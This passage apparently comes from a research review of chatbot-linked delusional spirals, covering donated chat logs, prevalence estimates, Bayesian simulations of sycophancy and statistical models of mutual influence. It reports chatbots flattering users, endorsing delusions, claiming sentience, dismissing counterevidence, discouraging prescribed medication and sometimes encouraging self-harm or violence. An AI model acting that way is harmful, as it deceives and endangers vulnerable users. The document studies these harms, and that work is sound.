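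An experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues suggests how these personas could spread without a wish to survive. The researchers gave two open models a passion, such as a love of books, and a tool for messaging other agents, then asked the models what they wanted to do. When the researchers shifted the models' internal activity towards the mystical themes, the models sent messages more often. The style itself seems to incline models to share, but the researchers caution that the shift may also have included direct encouragement to spread, left over from the texts they used to calculate it.

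### The dispute over "parasites"

Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms the user and also gets copied. The commenter nostalgebraist objected that this leaves out what users believe. Someone who thinks a conscious being is in distress has an obvious reason to post its messages, and nostalgebraist called this "misguided altruism". Describing Christianity only as a text that gets people to copy it would leave out belief in the same way. Lopez replied that good motives do not make the relationship harmless. She said many users also acted from an inflated sense of importance, which she believed the AI had planted and encouraged. Another commenter thought it more likely that the AI had reinforced feelings already there. Deciding between these explanations would require full transcripts.

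Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* applies the label "parasite" to the pattern of text that gets copied, rather than to the persona. On this view, a persona can be friendly, even sincerely so, while the pattern behind it spreads and harms the user. Douglas also predicted that strong selection would produce distinct strains for different platforms and audiences. If Spiral personas still all looked alike in late 2026, that would count against the theory.

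The lack of reliable numbers is a more basic problem. Lopez first wrote that most cases were "clearly" parasitic, but after a commenter asked for data, she changed this to say that they seemed parasitic to her. Based on her estimate of 190 million daily ChatGPT users, 2,000 cases would be about one user in 95,000, and 20,000 would be about one in 9,500. Nobody knows how many people briefly enjoyed a similar persona and then stopped talking to it.

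Relying on public posts also biases the sample. A search of Reddit finds only personas that led their users to post, so the ones Lopez found were bound to seem effective at prompting posts. Pollak and colleagues see clinical delusions as the visible extreme of a much wider shift in how people relate to AI. They may be right, but a collection of striking posts cannot show how wide the shift is.

AI agents have so far been poor at spreading such texts without human help. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but none was very successful. On a network the researchers built, agents distrusted the posts they read, and unrelated posts diluted the message. Spiral users, by contrast, trust the text and repeatedly paste it into new chats.

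### Decline and recovery

About half the accounts Lopez was tracking have stopped posting Spiral material since August 2025, according to CivAI. A moderator of a Reddit forum on AI safety, commenting on *Persona Parasitology*, had the impression that such submissions had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. Online enthusiasms often fade, so some of this decline would probably have happened anyway. Another commenter took the decline as evidence that the cause had been GPT-4o rather than a persona able to move between models. Lopez's observations partly support this view, since GPT-4o was practically the only model that produced Spiral personas unprompted, though users could restore one on almost any large model if they tried.

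Some people let go of these beliefs with the help of a second chatbot, as Brooks did with Gemini. One user quoted by CivAI had believed for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious. Then Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out and challenged ChatGPT's claims more firmly. The user asked ChatGPT whether any of it had been real, and it answered, "We were trying to please you." Lopez doubts this confession too, because by then it was probably the answer the user expected.

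## What 19 donated chat logs contain

Moore and colleagues, whose study includes the user with the ritual message, obtained the chat logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, enough to count how often the chatbots flattered these users, claimed to be conscious or endorsed a delusion. By comparison, Brooks's transcript covers one man, and the Reddit posts show what people chose to publish about their chatbots.

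### Where the logs came from

From September 2025 to January 2026, the researchers ran an online survey in which people could describe their experience and upload their logs. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by chatbots, and journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories. Brooks also helped put the researchers in touch with participants.

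The journalists' reporting confirmed the real-life events described in the logs of the people they referred. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with nine people who had been through a spiral. Moore's team reports that the interviews with its own participants matched their logs.

The researchers left out logs in other languages, files they could not process, and logs in which they saw no evidence of delusions. Every log in the study therefore contains delusions, so researchers can use the sample to describe spirals but not to estimate how often heavy chatbot use leads to one.

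The three largest logs contain more than half of the messages, and one of them has 121,415, nearly a third of the total. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, while the longest had 5,067. Where the logs identified the model, 81 per cent of messages came from chats with GPT-4o and 11.8 per cent from chats with GPT-5. Both models were sycophantic, but the researchers had too little data to compare them. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) have since turned the logs into a benchmark for testing models.

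Nine logs feature pseudoscientific theories and nine feature AI sentience, with some overlap. Stanford HAI's article about the study, *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), describes a pattern in which a person presents an unusual idea and the model affirms it. Some logs began differently. In one, the user asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot came up with "Stillness Wave Theory", a new framework for physics that the two then developed together. In another, the user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics wrongly.

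A third user showed the chatbot evidence against AI sentience, including articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed it, then persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others had "worked very hard to suppress". ChatGPT had used the same kind of defence when agencies did not answer Brooks.

### How a language model labelled the messages

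The researchers read samples of the logs and listed 53 behaviours to count, then cut the list to 28, which they call codes. Some apply to the user, such as expressing a delusional belief or treating the chatbot as a person. Others apply to the chatbot, such as claiming feelings, dismissing counterevidence or telling the user that other people admire them. Each code has a written definition with examples of messages that do and don't fit.

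The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check 391,562 messages against 28 codes, which was too much to do by hand. For each code, Gemini read a message along with the three before it and scored the match from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 usually counted as a match, but the codes about self-harm and violence required a 9. Because Gemini read only three earlier messages, it could easily mistake a story for a sincere claim if the user and chatbot had agreed to write the story fifty messages earlier.

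To check the labels, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, ten that Gemini had flagged and ten chosen at random, and had three people judge each one. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.566 between Gemini and the human majority, and 0.613 among the humans. On average, Gemini therefore agreed with the people nearly as much as they agreed with each other, but agreement varied widely between codes.

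| Behaviour | Average share of messages | Flagged messages in the sample that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot grants the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
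| User expresses a delusional belief | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The shares for chatbot behaviours are percentages of chatbot messages, and those for user behaviours are percentages of user messages. Each share is averaged over participants, so the person with 121,415 messages counts the same as the person with 125.

The sentience figure is the most reliable of these, and the figure for grand significance is much weaker. If human raters would reject nine of every 13 flagged messages throughout the logs, the true rate would be about 12 per cent instead of 37.5. Thirteen messages are too few to establish that, and the raters also had trouble applying this code. In the sample of 20, the three never all agreed that a message fitted it.

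The preprint also gives inconsistent figures for the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic, with more than 80 per cent in one place and more than 70 in another. Moore and colleagues give more than 70 per cent in their summary of the version published at the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). That figure is hard to interpret without ordinary conversations for comparison, which Adler's chart of Brooks's conversation also lacks. One of the codes for sycophancy, applied to 36.3 per cent of chatbot messages, covers restating what the user has just said, which therapists and helpful assistants also do routinely.

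Chatbots endorsed delusions in a larger share of their messages than users did, but this does not show that the chatbots were leading. If their messages were much longer than the users', as in Brooks's case, each had more room for a delusional claim. Counting messages also ignores their order. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) accounts for order with a statistical model of mutual influence.

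### Romance, sentience and longer conversations

Fifteen of the 19 participants expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, according to the FAccT summary; the preprint gives 19 in one passage and 15 in another. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

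Moore's team also found that conversations went on for longer after such messages. For each code, they fitted this equation to the individual messages:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × label + β₂ × position + error

The label is 1 if the message fits the code and 0 otherwise, and the position is the fraction of the conversation already completed. The number e^β₁ then estimates how many times as long the rest of the conversation is when the message fits the code. It was more than 2 for romantic messages, from either side, and more than 1.5 for claims of sentience. If a message halfway through a conversation typically had 40 messages after it, a romantic message at the same point would have had more than 80.

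This result does not establish that romance keeps people talking. The equation accounts for a message's relative position in the conversation, so having more messages after it means only that the whole conversation was longer. For example, a message halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages has about 500 after it. If people and chatbots tend to become affectionate only after hundreds of messages, romantic messages will mostly come from long conversations, and β₁ will be large even if romance never prolonged a chat.

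Differences between people could produce the same result. A lonely person might both chat for hours and fall in love with the chatbot, without either causing the other. Romance does seem to have been concentrated in the largest logs. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in an average of 9.1 per cent of their messages to each participant, but in about 23 per cent of their messages overall (45,086 messages), assuming they wrote half of all messages. The researchers allowed for similarities between one person's messages in their margins of error, but this does not remove the differences between people from the estimate itself.

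In their abstract, the researchers write that romance and sentience claims "could promote or result from" heavy use. In their conclusion, they are less careful and write that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations". An experiment that randomly varied how affectionate a chatbot was could separate cause from effect. Testing the abstract's suggestion that safeguards may weaken as conversations get longer would require comparing early and late messages in the same conversation.

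### Statements about suicide and violence

The researchers checked by hand every user message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. The chatbots acknowledged the person's pain after 66.2 per cent of the suicidal messages, and discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help after 56.4 per cent. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9 per cent. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

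After violent messages, the chatbots encouraged violence in 33.3 per cent of cases and discouraged it in 16.7 per cent, according to the FAccT summary. One passage of the preprint gives 17 per cent for encouragement, probably because it confuses the two figures. The percentages are uncertain because the researchers did not check all the chatbots' replies by hand. In the sample that was checked, raters confirmed only three of the ten replies flagged as facilitating violence and three of the ten flagged as discouraging it. Only two participants sent five or more violent messages.

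### How common such cases are

Nobody has counted delusional spirals in the population. There are three estimates of related things, and each counts something different.

About 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users and 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Shah and Morrin's *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) puts the number of users at 560,000. That is 0.07 per cent of the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had reported, as noted in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

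OpenAI worked with clinicians to define the warning signs and searched for them automatically. The company warns that its estimates may change materially, and that a search for something so rare will produce false alarms. Suppose 10 users in 100,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that caught all ten and wrongly flagged only 60 of the others would produce an estimate of 0.07 per cent, and six out of seven of its flags would be wrong. Missed cases would lower the estimate. Even an exact count would include people whose illness had nothing to do with ChatGPT, and people to whom ChatGPT responded well.

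*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest, from none to severe, on their potential to distort the user's view of reality. It rated 0.076 per cent, or about 1,140 conversations, as severe. This rate is close to OpenAI's only by coincidence, because it covers conversations in which Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or made things up. At 100 million conversations a day, it would mean about 76,000 such conversations a day.

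"Potential" means that the conversation could mislead someone, whether or not it did. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the researchers found evidence that the user had taken on a distorted belief, such as signs that they had acted on it. They regard this figure as a lower bound, since people who act on a false belief often don't come back to tell the chatbot.

Some of the severe cases closely resemble the donated logs. In one group, users' suspicions grew into elaborate stories of surveillance over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, while Claude answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Distortion escalated during the conversation in most of the groups examined. It came more often from Claude validating what users already believed, or being too precise about things nobody could know, than from Claude inventing false information. In a separate set of user-rated conversations,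 those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more thumbs-up than average, and RLHF can amplify this kind of bias.

For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so a spiral spread over twenty chats would look like twenty unrelated ones, some of them perhaps fairly mild. Their accuracy check was lenient because it counted ratings one level apart on a four-level scale as agreement, even when one was "moderate" and the other "severe". By that measure, the model agreed with a human more than 95 per cent of the time. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

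The third estimate comes from the Vanderbilt review, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched clinicians' notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI, then read the notes of patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. They found 28 patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use, of whom 17 (61 per cent) were in their first psychotic episode. The same was true of 3 of the 17 patients who had used AI harmlessly, for example to look up recipes, and 8 of the 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

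Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Clinicians may also ask new patients more questions, and so hear about chatbots more often. Age is less likely to explain the contrast with the harmless users, because the two groups had similar median ages, 27.5 and 29. Symptoms often begin before a patient sees a psychiatrist, so a first episode does not mean that the chatbot started the illness.

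The 28 patients are 0.013 per cent of everyone who received mental health care at one centre over more than three years. Bergson and colleagues describe this as converging with OpenAI's figures, but those are percentages of ChatGPT users or messages in a single week. According to Psychiatric News, the centre's clinicians began the review after noticing more patients with delusions related to AI, so the centre was not a random choice.

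They also looked for cases in which a chatbot had helped to develop the delusion through repeated dialogue, and found none. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because they had only the clinicians' notes, not the chat logs. Shah and Morrin report a case that shows how much a transcript can add. A man in his thirties came to a British emergency department after a week of mania that followed heavy use of psilocybin and other drugs. ChatGPT had told him that his brain "isn't fried. It's finally unboxed", offered branding ideas for his revelations and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors prescribed. When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, and treated his question as a strength.

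Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness. The man recovered and later reported that the same prompt in a different language model produced a suggestion to talk to a doctor. He does not mention including the long conversation that came before the prompt.

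## How user and chatbot reinforce each other

The donated logs show how often chatbots endorsed delusions, but not whether user and chatbot reinforced each other. In such a feedback loop, the chatbot agrees with the user's claim, which makes the user more confident and leads them to repeat it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a perfectly rational user to test whether this happens only to people who reason badly.

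### A flattering chatbot and a perfect reasoner

The simulated user is trying to work out which of two claims is true, for example that vaccines are safe (the true claim) or that they are dangerous. She starts out giving each claim a 50 per cent chance. In each round, she first states an opinion at random, weighted by her belief, so if she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70 per cent chance of saying so. The chatbot then looks up two relevant facts, like the day's headlines, and chooses one thing to tell her. Finally, she updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

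Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and otherwise away from it, and the user knows these odds. The chatbot is sycophantic with probability π and otherwise impartial. When impartial, it reports one of its two facts at random. When sycophantic, it reports whatever will most raise the user's belief in the opinion she has just stated, making up a fact if necessary. The chatbot is not designed to convince her of any particular claim, and it is not told which claim is true.

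Suppose she says that vaccines worry her, and the chatbot replies with a report of a severe allergic reaction. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so she reasons that she would hear an alarming report with probability 3/5 if vaccines were dangerous and 2/5 if they were safe:

P(dangerous | report) = (3/5 × 1/2) / (3/5 × 1/2 + 2/5 × 1/2) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

Her belief that vaccines are dangerous rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Her calculation is correct, but it rests on a false assumption about how the chatbot chose the report. In the next round she is more likely to voice the fear, and a flattering chatbot will then give her another reason for it. Each alarming reply multiplies her odds by 1.5, so two raise her belief to 69 per cent. Once she has heard twelve more alarming replies than reassuring ones, she is over 99 per cent sure.

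Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as the user reaching 99 per cent confidence in the false claim within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of π. By the arithmetic above, bad luck alone produces a spiral in fewer than one in a hundred conversations with an impartial chatbot. At π = 1, half the conversations ended in a spiral. The replies then contained no information about vaccines, so the user became certain of whichever opinion she happened to favour early on. Even a chatbot that flattered her in a tenth of rounds caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one.

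A chatbot that made up answers at random, whatever the user thought, also caused spirals, but fewer than the flattering chatbot at every level of π above zero. A random falsehood may push the user either way, whereas a flattering one pushes her further in the direction she already leans.

### Why truthful chatbots and wary users still spiral

Chandra and colleagues tested whether stopping the chatbot from making things up would prevent spirals. They simulated a sycophantic chatbot that had to report one of its two facts but could choose which. Spirals became rarer, but they were still more common at higher values of π.

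This happens because the chatbot can usually find a fact that supports the user's opinion. Each of the two facts has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth, so both do in only 36 per cent of rounds. In the other 64 per cent, a truthful flatterer can support a user's false claim with a real fact, whereas an impartial chatbot would report a misleading fact in only 40 per cent of all rounds. When the user voices the true opinion, the flatterer misleads her only if both facts point the wrong way, which happens in 16 per cent of rounds.

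For an undecided user, these two figures average 40 per cent, so at first the truthful flatterer is no worse than an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than about 71 per cent sure of the false claim, most of its replies strengthen her belief. If the chatbot can also invent facts, that threshold drops to 50 per cent. Banning falsehoods therefore gives her some protection, but three misleading replies at the start, which can occur by chance, are enough to take her past the higher threshold.

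The other remedy is to warn the user. In this version she knows exactly how a flatterer picks its replies, but has to infer from the conversation how often this chatbot flatters her. Spirals became much rarer. When the chatbot flattered her most of the time, she noticed that its replies followed her own opinions and stopped learning from them. Moderate flattery was harder to detect, and the chatbot was informative too often for her to ignore it. When the rate of flattery, π, was between 0.1 and 0.5, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to present can raise the conviction rate even if the judge knows the strategy.

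With both remedies together, spirals were rarer than for an unwarned user but still became more common as π rose. For a warned user, the truthful flatterer was more dangerous than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selected truths leave fewer statistical traces of flattery than inventions. As a rough guide to real chatbots, they cite 2025 measurements by Fanous and colleagues that correspond to a π of 50 to 70 per cent.

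The simulated ideal user is meant as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a chatbot's influence. That seems right for someone who gets all their evidence from one chatbot, but a real person can also consult another source. Allan Brooks was not an ideal reasoner, but he could describe his theory to Gemini, which the simulated user cannot do.

The simulated chatbot also doesn't take its own earlier replies into account. When it flatters, it responds only to the opinion the user has just stated, so having supported a claim nine times does not make it more likely to support it a tenth time. Only the user's beliefs carry over from one turn to the next. A real model's context includes its own earlier replies, so those could also contribute to the escalation.

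### GPT-4o-mini on both sides

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, used a language model to simulate both sides of conversations between users and a chatbot. Folie à deux is the psychiatric name for a delusion shared by two closely connected people. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played users with different levels of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, which ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each conversation lasted ten turns and began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

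Across 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other, even after the researchers accounted for how paranoid each speaker had been before. The coefficient was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user, where zero would mean no relationship.

The researchers caused some of this loop by telling some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The user was also a language model, and language models tend to pick up their partner's tone. Dohnány and colleagues accept that the simulation provides little evidence of how people think, but regard it as better evidence of how a chatbot adapts to a paranoid user.

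### Four paths of influence in the donated logs

Mehta and colleagues looked for the loop in real conversations, using the 19 participants' logs and a language model's labels for delusional messages. They studied four paths by which one delusional message might change the chance of further ones. A user's message can influence the chatbot's later replies (mirroring), and a chatbot's reply can influence the user's later messages (reinforcement). Each speaker's messages can also influence their own later messages (*self-influence*), which the researchers call entrenchment in users and self-consistency in chatbots.

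For each path, their statistical model keeps a running total called a latent state, because nobody can observe it directly. Every delusional message adds one to the total, which then shrinks by a fixed proportion each time the influenced speaker takes a turn:

new state = e^(−λ) × (previous state + new delusional messages)

The decay rate λ determines how quickly the influence fades. If delusional messages come faster than the old ones fade, their effects pile up. For the chatbot's next reply, the model then combines the two paths that lead to the chatbot:

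log-odds of a delusional reply = baseline + β₁ × state from the user's messages + β₂ × state from the chatbot's own replies

Log-odds express a probability as the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 50 per cent has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Influences from several messages can be added together as log-odds without the probability ever going over 100 per cent.

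Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbots influenced the users by fitting the same model without the path from chatbot to user, so that users develop their delusions alone and the chatbots only echo them. The full model fitted the logs far better. The statistic comparing the two was 2,988, and chance alone would produce a value above about 16 only once in a thousand times. The chatbot's recent messages therefore help predict what the user writes next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

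### How strong each influence is

These are the estimates for the four paths. Apart from the half-lives, all the figures are in log-odds.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life, in turns of the influenced speaker | Effect on that speaker's next message | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
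| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.24 |

The effect on the next message is smaller than β because, according to the appendix, the formula applies one step of decay before a message has any effect. This reduces the effect of a user's message on the chatbot's next reply by 78 per cent, from 5.68 to 1.25. Mehta and colleagues describe the user's influence on the chatbot as strong but short-lived. It is the largest immediate effect, but only about a third larger than the effect of the chatbot's own previous reply. One turn later it has fallen to 0.28, while the effect of the chatbot's reply is still 0.73.

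They also find that chatbots influence users for longer than users influence chatbots. However, the chatbot's influence does not exceed the user's until the third turn, when both are below 0.1.

Self-influence builds up over consecutive delusional replies. When neither side has written anything delusional so far, the chatbot's average baseline log-odds of a delusional reply are −2.57, or a probability of about 7 per cent. If the chatbot then writes one, the log-odds for its next reply rise by 0.95 to −1.62, or about 17 per cent. After a second delusional reply, the first still contributes 0.73 and the second adds 0.95, so the chance is 29 per cent. It is about 42 per cent after three in a row and 52 per cent after four. If the run continued, the chance would level off at around 80 per cent.

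The user has not endorsed anything in this example. A delusional message from the user would raise the chance from 52 to 79 per cent after the fourth reply, compared with from 7 to 21 per cent at the start of the conversation.

Recovery is gradual. If the chatbot's fifth reply contains nothing delusional, the chance that the sixth will is still about 37 per cent, five times the baseline. If the sixth doesn't either, the chance for the seventh is about 27 per cent. One sensible reply is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot has returned to its default behaviour. The example uses averages, and individual figures varied considerably among the 19 participants.

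Across the logs, the chatbot's self-influence was the largest of the four influences, averaging 1.09, or about three times the baseline odds. It was above 2 for about a quarter of the chatbots' replies, which multiplies the odds by more than seven. The users' self-influence was that high for only 3 per cent of their messages. High levels also tended to last. The chatbot's self-influence at one reply was still correlated with its level 17 replies later, while the correlation for the user's influence on the chatbot lasted only four replies. A single reply loses half its influence in two and a half turns, so new delusional replies must have kept the level high.

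Mehta and colleagues conclude that the user can start a delusion and the chatbot then keeps it going. Their estimates suggest that a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies matters more than sycophancy, which most public discussion blames. They identify sycophancy with the influence that user and chatbot have on each other. Developers generally want a model to be consistent, but consistency also preserves its mistakes. The researchers recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether it avoids one.

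Users also influenced themselves. The effect of a delusional message on the same writer's next message was 0.95 for chatbots and 0.76 for users, with almost the same half-life. The averages of 1.09 for chatbots and 0.39 for users differ mostly because chatbots wrote delusional messages nearly twice as often, which added more to their running totals. Self-influence may have caused some of that higher frequency.

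### What else could look like self-influence

The evidence for all four paths is Granger causality. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if it helps predict the second better than the second's own past does alone. A falling barometer passes this test for storms, though it doesn't cause them. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that such a pattern is necessary for real influence but cannot prove it, since something unmeasured may be driving both speakers.

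The topic of a conversation is the most obvious candidate. Suppose half of a participant's chats are about recipes and contain no delusional replies. The other half are about an awakened AI, and each reply has a 50 per cent chance of being delusional, whatever the chatbot wrote before. This chatbot has no self-influence. Yet across all the chats, half of the replies that follow a delusional reply are also delusional, compared with 17 per cent of those that follow a non-delusional one. The previous reply helps predict the next one only because it indicates the chat's topic.

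Mehta and colleagues used a baseline for each participant but not for each conversation, so their model could count the effect of a lasting topic as self-influence. A topic can last for hundreds of messages, so this error is particularly likely on the paths where influence fades slowly. Separate baselines for each conversation would reduce it, except when the topic changes partway through. Experiments can avoid the error by keeping the user's messages fixed and changing only the chatbot's earlier replies.

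Errors in the labels could distort the estimates in either direction. The labelling model also read the few messages before the one it was labelling, so a delusional chatbot reply could make an ambiguous next reply look delusional too. The estimate of the chatbot's influence on itself would then be too high. Random errors usually make an influence look weaker. They may have lowered the estimate of the users' influence more than the chatbots', because human raters rejected a larger share of the flagged user messages than of the flagged chatbot messages. Mehta and colleagues note that their model treats every label as correct.

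It also treats all other messages alike. A reply that explains why the theory is wrong counts the same as one about an unrelated topic, since both add zero and let the old influence fade. The estimates therefore do not measure how much a firm correction would help, which the researchers list as a subject for further work.

They defend relying on the order of messages by arguing that the best experiment would be unethical, because it would draw people into long delusional episodes. They also accept that results from 19 people who had severe episodes and donated their logs to a study of harm may not apply to chatbot users in general. They add that even a very small share of users can amount to hundreds of thousands of people. That is a good reason to study such cases, but it doesn't remove the sample's bias. People whose chatbot corrected itself after one bad reply had little reason to donate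 their logs, so the sample probably makes delusional replies look more persistent than they usually are.

### Do chatbots cause delusions or only colour them?

People have long had delusions about new technology, believing that radios were listening to them, satellites were spying on them or implanted chips were tracking them, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. Psychiatrists don't generally conclude that radio causes psychosis. People may use the technology of their time to explain experiences they cannot understand, according to a 2023 paper by Higgins and colleagues that Augustin and colleagues quote. On this view, someone who now believes that ChatGPT is sending secret messages might have believed the same of a television in 1960, because the illness would have developed anyway and the chatbot only supplied its theme.

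Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist and one of Augustin's co-authors, told Scientific American that AI is different because it is interactive. Someone may believe that a radio is listening to them, but a chatbot can reply to confirm such a belief and suggest who else might be listening. Augustin and colleagues propose that delusions about technology may be giving way to delusions that people construct through interaction with it. They call this a working hypothesis and leave open whether it involves a new mechanism or a stronger version of an old one.

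"Cause" can also mean several things. Flathers and colleagues distinguish a chatbot that worsens existing symptoms (an amplifier) from one that brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person (a catalyst), and Augustin's review adopts their typology. A catalyst is much harder to demonstrate. Pierre and colleagues published the first clinical case of a new psychosis associated with AI. Their patient relapsed after stopping antipsychotic medication and then returning to the chatbot, and either change could explain the relapse.

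*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) takes a position between these two. Osler, a philosopher, starts from distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend beyond one person's head. A man with memory loss may remember an address partly through his notebook, and a long-married couple may piece together memories of a holiday that neither could fully recall alone. A delusion can be distributed in the same way between a user and a chatbot. A chatbot stores and returns ideas like the notebook, but it can also confirm them like the spouse, which can make a private suspicion feel like a shared reality.

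Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle in December 2021 with a loaded crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told Sarai, his companion on the chatbot app Replika, that he was a trained assassin from the Sith, the villains of *Star Wars*. The chatbot assured him that he was "well trained" and that his plan could work. Chail brought the belief to the conversation, but the chatbot's answers helped to sustain and develop it. "Distributed" is a good description of this delusion, but it leaves open whether Chail would have gone to Windsor anyway, which a court or a developer would want to know.

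Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) found some evidence in *AI Psychosis* that the user's starting point matters. They built simulated users from the posts of real Reddit users and had them talk to three language models for 34 turns. One group was based on 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices. The other was based on people with similar writing habits who posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering. Delusion-related language increased in the first group but stayed level or declined in the second, as one would expect if chatbots amplify users' existing tendencies.

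The measure is rather loose. A classifier scored how closely a message resembled posts from the same mental health forums that the simulated users were imitating, and some of those forums deal with depersonalisation (feeling detached from oneself) and excessive daydreaming rather than delusions. Still, scores rose much less when the researchers had the chatbots take the user's current score into account in their replies. The chatbots' replies therefore affected what these simulated users wrote, which should not have happened if the users' course had been fixed from the start.

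Real people can take part in such experiments if the false belief is harmless. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 with the help of a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In this kind of task, many people guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers that go up by two. If the chatbot then offers 8, 10, 12, the example fits both the guess and the real rule, so it seems to confirm the guess without testing it. Learning that 2, 8, 14 also fits the real rule would show that the guess is wrong.

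Batista and Griffiths had predicted the result with a Bayesian argument much like Chandra's. If a chatbot generates its evidence from the user's own guess, a large group of perfectly rational users will on average end up no closer to the truth, while each becomes more confident. In the experiment, 29.5 per cent of people who saw random even numbers found the rule, compared with 5.9 per cent of those who used the chatbot with no special instructions about which examples to give. That chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one that the researchers had told to confirm their guesses. The confirming chatbot gave only sequences that obeyed the real rule, so it misled people through its choice of examples, as Chandra's truthful flatterer did.

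The comparison of confidence is less reliable, because 16 per cent of the people who saw random numbers left without giving a final rating, compared with 2 per cent of those with the confirming chatbot. But the researchers assigned people to chatbots at random, so the difference in how many found the rule is good evidence that a chatbot's replies can affect what its user believes. Most people spent about five minutes on the task and had no personal stake in the answer, so their beliefs about three numbers were very different from a delusion that persists despite a brother's alarm and weeks without proper sleep.

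## The same history given to different models

The donated logs record what each chatbot wrote, but not what it would have written after a different conversation or what another chatbot would have written after the same one. A *replay test* addresses both questions by giving a model a fixed earlier conversation and examining only its next reply.

A researcher cuts off a transcript after one of the user's messages and sends it to a model through the company's programming interface (API). The model treats the chatbot's messages in the transcript as its own and writes one reply, which the researcher scores and discards. The researcher can send the same transcript to other models to see how much the reply depends on the model, or vary the *context depth*, the number of messages the model receives before the one it must answer, to see how much the reply depends on the history.

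The New York Times ran an informal version of this test when it had other chatbots continue Allan Brooks's conversation. The test is somewhat artificial because a replay can put a model in a position it would never have reached by itself. But models also take over such conversations in real use, when a company updates its chatbot and the user continues the same chat.

### More history, better or worse replies

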